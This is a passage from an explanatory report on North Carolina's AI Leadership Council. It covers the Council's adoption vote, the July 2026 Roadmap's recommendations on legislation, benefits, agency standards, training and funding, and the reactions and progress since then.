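The first reading is the usual one. Robert's Rules' *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the publishers of the standard American guide to parliamentary procedure, explains that an unqualified two-thirds requirement means two-thirds of the votes cast. A group has to say so explicitly if it wants to count everyone present or its entire membership. The order does not adopt Robert's Rules, but its wording also supports that reading. It defines a quorum as a simple majority "of Council members" and leaves those words out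 of the two-thirds rule. The Council had a quorum, since 18 of its 27 listed members attended.

State officials treated the Roadmap as adopted. If a court or a later governor read the rule differently, that would probably matter little in practice, because the Council only gives advice, which Stein could follow anyway.

The absences may matter more politically. Attendance fell from 24 of the 27 members in November to 23 in January, 21 in April and 18 in June, counting the stand-ins who represented one member at each of the first two meetings. Hawkins, who joined the June meeting online, was the only legislator to vote. Salvador attended the first two meetings and missed the next two. Todd Johnson and Jake Johnson, both Republicans, missed all four, and the minutes give no reasons. They may have contributed in other ways, but the Council adopted its strategy without a recorded vote from either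 of them, even though its co-chairs called the General Assembly's support "crucial".

At the end of the June meeting, staff said the Council would keep meeting quarterly and might form new subcommittees to carry out the Roadmap. The order calls for the quarterly meetings to be in person, but two of the first four were online. As of December 2026, no minutes of a later meeting appear to be public.

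## The July 2026 roadmap and what has followed

NCDIT released the AI Leadership Council's Roadmap on 1 July 2026, three weeks after the 16 to 1 vote. Its 17 goals, and the 25 recommendations under them, are grouped under three headings. Protect, with 11 recommendations, covers harm to residents, lost jobs, data centres and the state's own use of AI. Prepare, with five, covers schools, training and credentials. Transform, with nine, covers better public services and the shared tools, data and computing power behind them.

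Each recommendation has a completion date and at least one owner, the body responsible for carrying it out. The dates run from September 2026 to December 2028, the month the order expires, and 12 of the 25 fall by June 2027. NCDIT owns 16 recommendations, five of them alone. The Council wrote that it had also identified secondary owners and funding sources, but it left them out of the published Roadmap.

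Some of the goals are more ambitious than the recommendations under them. For example, one goal is to make all schools "AI-ready", but the state would only encourage school systems to adopt AI policies, guidelines and training plans. Three other recommendations begin with "explore".

### Laws proposed for 2027

The Council wants the Governor's Office and the General Assembly to have a package of laws on child safety, privacy and fraud ready by March 2027. The child-safety laws would encourage companies to design non-addictive products and would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. The privacy laws would set minimum statewide protections for residents' data. Other measures would protect older people and others especially vulnerable to AI-driven scams and manipulation.

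The Council did not draft these laws or specify which companies they would cover and who would enforce them. Those two questions are the most likely to divide legislators. Legislators can build on some existing work, including House Bill 375, a bipartisan bill from 2025 that would require disclaimers on political advertisements made with AI and outlaw the distribution of deepfakes.

The December 2025 federal order against conflicting state AI policies poses a greater risk to this package than to the Council's own advice, because the new laws would bind companies. According to the Council's January minutes, Piccione told members that the order includes protections for older and younger people. The parts on children and elder fraud are therefore probably the safest, while a broad privacy law would be more likely to put federal broadband money at risk.

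Some state officials are asking Congress to leave these options open. North Carolina House Resolution 1177 asks Congress to preserve the state's authority to regulate AI in consumer protection, according to its full title in PRIA's *NC HR1177 2025*. Its last recorded action was a referral to the House Rules Committee on 4 May 2026 (North Carolina General Assembly, 2026). In September, Attorney General Jeff Jackson and 25 other attorneys general asked Congress for federal safety standards that would not override existing state laws (Eastwood, 2026, *A.G. Jackson Urges Congress To Establish Federal AI Regulations*).

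The proposals on unemployment, also due by March 2027, are more specific. The state would change the data it collects from employers' layoff (WARN) notices to identify jobs lost to AI. Universities would help gather more detailed figures on unemployment and course enrolment, which might reveal a problem earlier. The Council also wants legislators to allow short-time compensation, which pays partial unemployment benefits to workers whose hours have been cut. Legislators filed bills for this in both chambers in 2023.

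The new layoff data would depend on employers' explanations for cutting jobs. A company that adopts AI and stops hiring, without laying anyone off, would probably not appear in the data. Short-time compensation works best when demand for labour falls temporarily, so it would do less for people whose tasks AI has permanently taken over. Those workers would need the Council's proposed career transition programme, which is not due until December 2028. It would use labour-market data to find people at risk and connect them with short courses, apprenticeships and employers.

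The Council recommends that independent evaluators measure and publicly report data centres' effects on land, water, energy and public health by June 2027. It cites a Duke Energy forecast that demand on the company's two North Carolina systems will grow by between 16% and 60% over the next 15 years. Demand across the whole state grew by 7% over the past two decades.

A new law would require the developers and operators of AI data centres to disclose their consumption in a standard form. Evaluators could begin without the law, but they would have to rely on whatever companies chose to share. The recommendation would not limit data centres' power or water use, or decide who pays for the extra supply.

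Legislators had already introduced bills on these subjects before the Roadmap came out. LegiPlex's *North Carolina 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* lists a Datacenter Transparency Act, a Children's Safe Screens Act and a bill on protecting workers in the age of AI, all of them in committee as of June. The workers' bill went to the Senate's appropriations committee on 5 May, according to the North Carolina General Assembly (2026). A newly elected legislature meets in 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then.

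### Rules for state agencies

The Roadmap's clearest limit on AI concerns public benefits. By March 2027, NCDIT would ensure that AI systems do not make final decisions about who receives them. Agencies could still use AI to look for patterns of fraud or overuse, but they would have to disclose any use of AI in deciding eligibility. Residents could refuse to have their data shared or used in AI models beyond what the benefit programme requires.

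Much would depend on how agencies interpret "final". A caseworker with hundreds of files might approve nearly everything a system recommends, and a fraud alert could delay someone's payments long before anyone makes a final decision. In April, members wanted residents to be able to appeal to a human. The Roadmap's principles support people's ability to challenge outcomes, but its benefits recommendation does not include an appeal.

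The Council also wants minimum standards that every AI tool must meet before an agency deploys it and throughout its use. NCDIT would sort systems by risk and write plans for dealing with problems such as bias, inaccuracy and declining performance. Every system would need continuing monitoring, whatever its risk level, and NCDIT would reassess the risks twice a year. These standards were due in September 2026, the earliest date in the Roadmap. They overlap heavily with the governance framework that Stein had already told the Accelerator to write, so the Council mainly added a deadline.

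Each Cabinet agency would appoint an AI Liaison by December 2027 to enforce the standards. The liaison would spend at least half their time on oversight, rising to full time as the agency used more AI. They would keep the agency's AI inventory, help monitor approved tools, uphold whistleblower protections and be the main contact for serious complaints. The Council says liaisons must have enough authority to hold their agencies to the standards.

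A survey by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) suggests that the Council identified a real problem. NASCIO asked 33 states and territories about the officials who lead their AI work. According to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026), 75% named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. Only 44% could set statewide AI policies on their own, and just over half could enforce compliance.

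These officials work across a whole state, so the figures do not directly measure conditions inside individual agencies. They do show that governments often assign responsibility for AI without the people, money or authority needed to carry it out. The liaison proposal would help with staff time and authority, but it provides no money. An agency could meet the 50% minimum by reassigning half of an existing employee's time. The liaison might also have to challenge projects favoured by the leaders who chose them, and the Council proposed no protection from that pressure beyond the general reference to whistleblowers.

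The timing is also awkward, because if NCDIT finished the standards on schedule, agencies would have 15 months to apply them before liaisons had to be in place. Until then, enforcement would fall largely to the existing oversight committees, whose members all have other jobs.

### Literacy and training

Stein's order asked the Council to recommend a strategy for public AI literacy. The Council's main proposal is a free training programme that would reach all 100 counties by June 2028. Community colleges, public libraries, career centres and similar institutions would offer it in person and online. Residents would learn what AI is and how to use it responsibly, recognise scams and stay safe online. These subjects closely match those listed in the order. The programme is also meant to serve older and rural residents and people with limited internet access.

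The Council set no target for how many people should take the training or what they should be able to do afterwards. The goal could technically be met if one library in each county had a few participants. The Department of Justice, a partner named in the order, is not an owner either, although the Council cites its guide to scams against older people as existing work.

Local communities are supposed to help shape the curriculum, and some of the research for that may have begun. GovTech's *UNC to Partner With Public Libraries for Statewide AI Study* (2026) reported in June that UNC-Chapel Hill researchers planned to work with public libraries to learn how communities are responding to AI and design suitable literacy programmes.

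The Council set a goal of giving more than 50,000 residents credentials in AI skills that help them find work. By September 2028, community colleges, universities and career centres would offer micro-credentials, which are short qualifications that people can combine. These would range from basic AI literacy to technical and leadership courses. The Council did not set a target for each level, so the state could reach 50,000 mostly with introductory certificates, which may do little for people's job prospects. The plan to track which retraining courses lead to employment is part of the career transition programme, but tracking would be at least as useful for these credentials.

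State employees would get training by March 2027, with separate courses for technical staff, non-technical staff and leaders. The courses would be tailored to particular agencies and roles, whereas much of the online material available now is general. Agencies would also have "change leaders" who help colleagues use AI, and groups in which staff share what they have learned.

Under a related recommendation, agencies would identify which positions need specialist AI knowledge and add basic AI skills to new-employee training. That work is due in September 2027, six months after the training system is due. NCDIT may therefore have to design courses for different roles before agencies finish deciding what those roles need.

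### Money and the General Assembly

In their letter introducing the Roadmap, the co-chairs wrote that the state would have to "realign its existing funding" for most of the recommendations and seek more money from government and other sources for others. They gave no cost estimates, so the division below between work agencies could do with existing resources and work that would need more money is approximate.

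| What is needed | Recommendations, by completion date |
|---|---|
| Mostly existing powers and staff | AI standards (September 2026); public reporting and internal marketplace (December 2026); benefits safeguards and school AI policies (March 2027); procurement guidance and sharing of cyber threats (June 2027); contingency plan and assessment of staff skills (September 2027); verification of official content (March 2028); employer coalition on entry-level skills (June 2028) |
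| Probably new or redirected money | State employee training (March 2027); synthetic data (June 2027); AI liaisons, state apprenticeships, digital services and state computing power (December 2027); public literacy training and computing power for universities and start-ups (June 2028); micro-credentials (September 2028); career transition programme and outside partnerships (December 2028) |
| New laws | Child-safety, privacy and fraud package and unemployment measures (March 2027); mandatory data-centre disclosure (June 2027) |

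The General Assembly is an owner of only three recommendations, but it influences many more because it controls spending. Even some of the cheaper work could suffer if NCDIT has to do most of it at once. This matters for synthetic data, for example, because the Accelerator needs it to expand into pilots based on sensitive records. The Roadmap's June 2027 date for synthetic data is the closest thing to a public schedule for that expansion.

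Stein signed the state's first full budget in more than two years on 7 July, six days after the Roadmap's release. He praised its investments in community colleges and cybersecurity and its repeal of tax exemptions for data centres' electricity use, but criticised legislators for cutting more than 1,000 state government positions (North Carolina Governor's Office, *Governor Stein Signs State Budget, Enacting Historic Pay Raises for Teachers*, 2026). Perchick (2026) reported in *Gov. Stein signs $34.4B NC budget into law* that the budget also reduced the governor's powers.

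Stein's signing statement did not mention the Roadmap, and it is unclear whether the $34.4 billion budget includes money specifically for it. The money for community colleges could help indirectly, because the college system is an owner of six recommendations, including all five under Prepare. But the job cuts could make it harder for agencies to staff new duties such as the liaison role. A separate bill to fund AI tools for state websites through NCDIT was in committee, according to PRIA's *NC HB1097 2025*.

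Before Stein signed the budget, News From The States reported that it would require school districts and charter schools to adopt AI policies and teachers to complete AI training by 30 June 2028. If the final law kept those terms, it requires what the Council recommended only encouraging. The North Carolina General Assembly's *2026 Appropriations Act* (2026) requires the State Board of Education to add AI literacy to its computer science standards by the 2028–29 school year and to update the AI content every two years.

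Education seems to be the easiest part of AI policy for the two parties to agree on. In June, *Putting guardrails on AI in education. Bipartisan support for NC legislation* (Taylor and Denning, 2026) reported broad support among legislators for requiring schools to teach about AI and setting ethical limits on it. The 12 June edition of the *Old North State Report* (2026), a political newsletter from the law firm Nelson Mullins, described House Bill 301, which combined AI education with rules on minors' use of social media.

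Legislators also formed an AI Caucus in June, with members from both parties and chambers. Its aims of innovation, preparing workers, digital literacy, consumer protection and ethical use overlap with the Council's. The 19 June edition of Nelson Mullins' *Old North State Report* (2026) based its account of the caucus on a newsletter from Representative Zack Hawkins, the only legislator who voted on the Roadmap. The caucus could provide sponsors from both parties for the 2027 package, which would help make up for the Republican members' absence from the Council's meetings. But a caucus is not a legislative committee, and neither that account nor NCDIT's announcement of the Roadmap describes a formal role for it in carrying out the recommendations.

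### Reactions to the Roadmap

The Roadmap received little press attention. Charnoff's *Stein announces creation of AI Strategic Roadmap* (2026) covered it for public radio in 133 words. *New strategic roadmap from governor's AI Leadership Council calls for more partnerships* (2026), from the education news site EdNC, gave a much fuller account that concentrated on schools, colleges and retraining. It quoted Tracy Schmeltzer, a dean at Wayne Community College, who was proud to support the state's work on AI literacy and said graduates in every field needed to know how to evaluate AI. The Council cites the AI certificates her college already offers as an example.

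Labour and environmental groups, including Drummond's union, the Center for Progressive Reform and NC WARN, were much less satisfied. Their objections are strongest on jobs and data centres, where most of the protection depends on laws that legislators have not passed. They are weaker on the state's own use of AI, because NCDIT can impose many of the proposed safeguards without new legislation.

Business groups had less reason to object, since the Roadmap imposes nothing on companies directly. NC Chamber, the state's main business lobby, did not mention the Roadmap in the 19 November edition of *This Week at the Capital* (2026), and none of the bills it was tracking were primarily about AI. The Chamber opposed a workforce bill because of a section on data coordination. That may be an early sign of resistance to the Council's plans for more detailed data on workers, although the Chamber did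 not make that connection.

In October, the columnist John Hood argued in *North Carolina must adapt to AI* that the state had neither the legal authority nor the technical capacity to slow AI development, and should instead prepare its schools, regulations and infrastructure. He also distinguished teaching students to use AI from letting it replace rigorous teaching.

Commerce Secretary Lee Lilley, the Council's co-chair, continued to stress economic opportunity. In August he said the state needed to capitalise on the AI boom, even as some local governments struggled with concerns about rapid data-centre growth (Laissle, 2026, *NC commerce secretary says state needs to capitalize on AI boom*). His department shares responsibility for the unemployment proposals, so he will have to promote AI investment while preparing for the job losses it may cause.

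### Progress since July

Three recommendations had completion dates in 2026. NCDIT was due to finish the minimum standards in September, but it is unclear whether it did. Public reporting of AI uses and an internal marketplace of approved tools are due in December.

The public reporting would cover all high-risk uses and some others that directly affect residents, with plain-language dashboards and a way for people to comment. Other states already do similar reporting. Maryland's dashboard includes 75 use cases, and Connecticut lists 31 AI systems. North Carolina would start further behind because the high-risk list that Stein ordered in 2025 does not appear to be online yet.

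The marketplace would let agencies find and reuse approved AI tools, code and secure datasets instead of building their own. NCDIT and agency leaders would have to check each tool for safety before adding it and monitor it afterwards. Only state employees would use the marketplace, so the public may not know it has opened unless NCDIT announces it.

The public record shows no meeting of the North Carolina AI Leadership Council since June. According to the Council's June minutes, staff promised a second Roadmap in June 2027 with progress updates and any new tasks. All three proposals that need new laws are due for completion by then.
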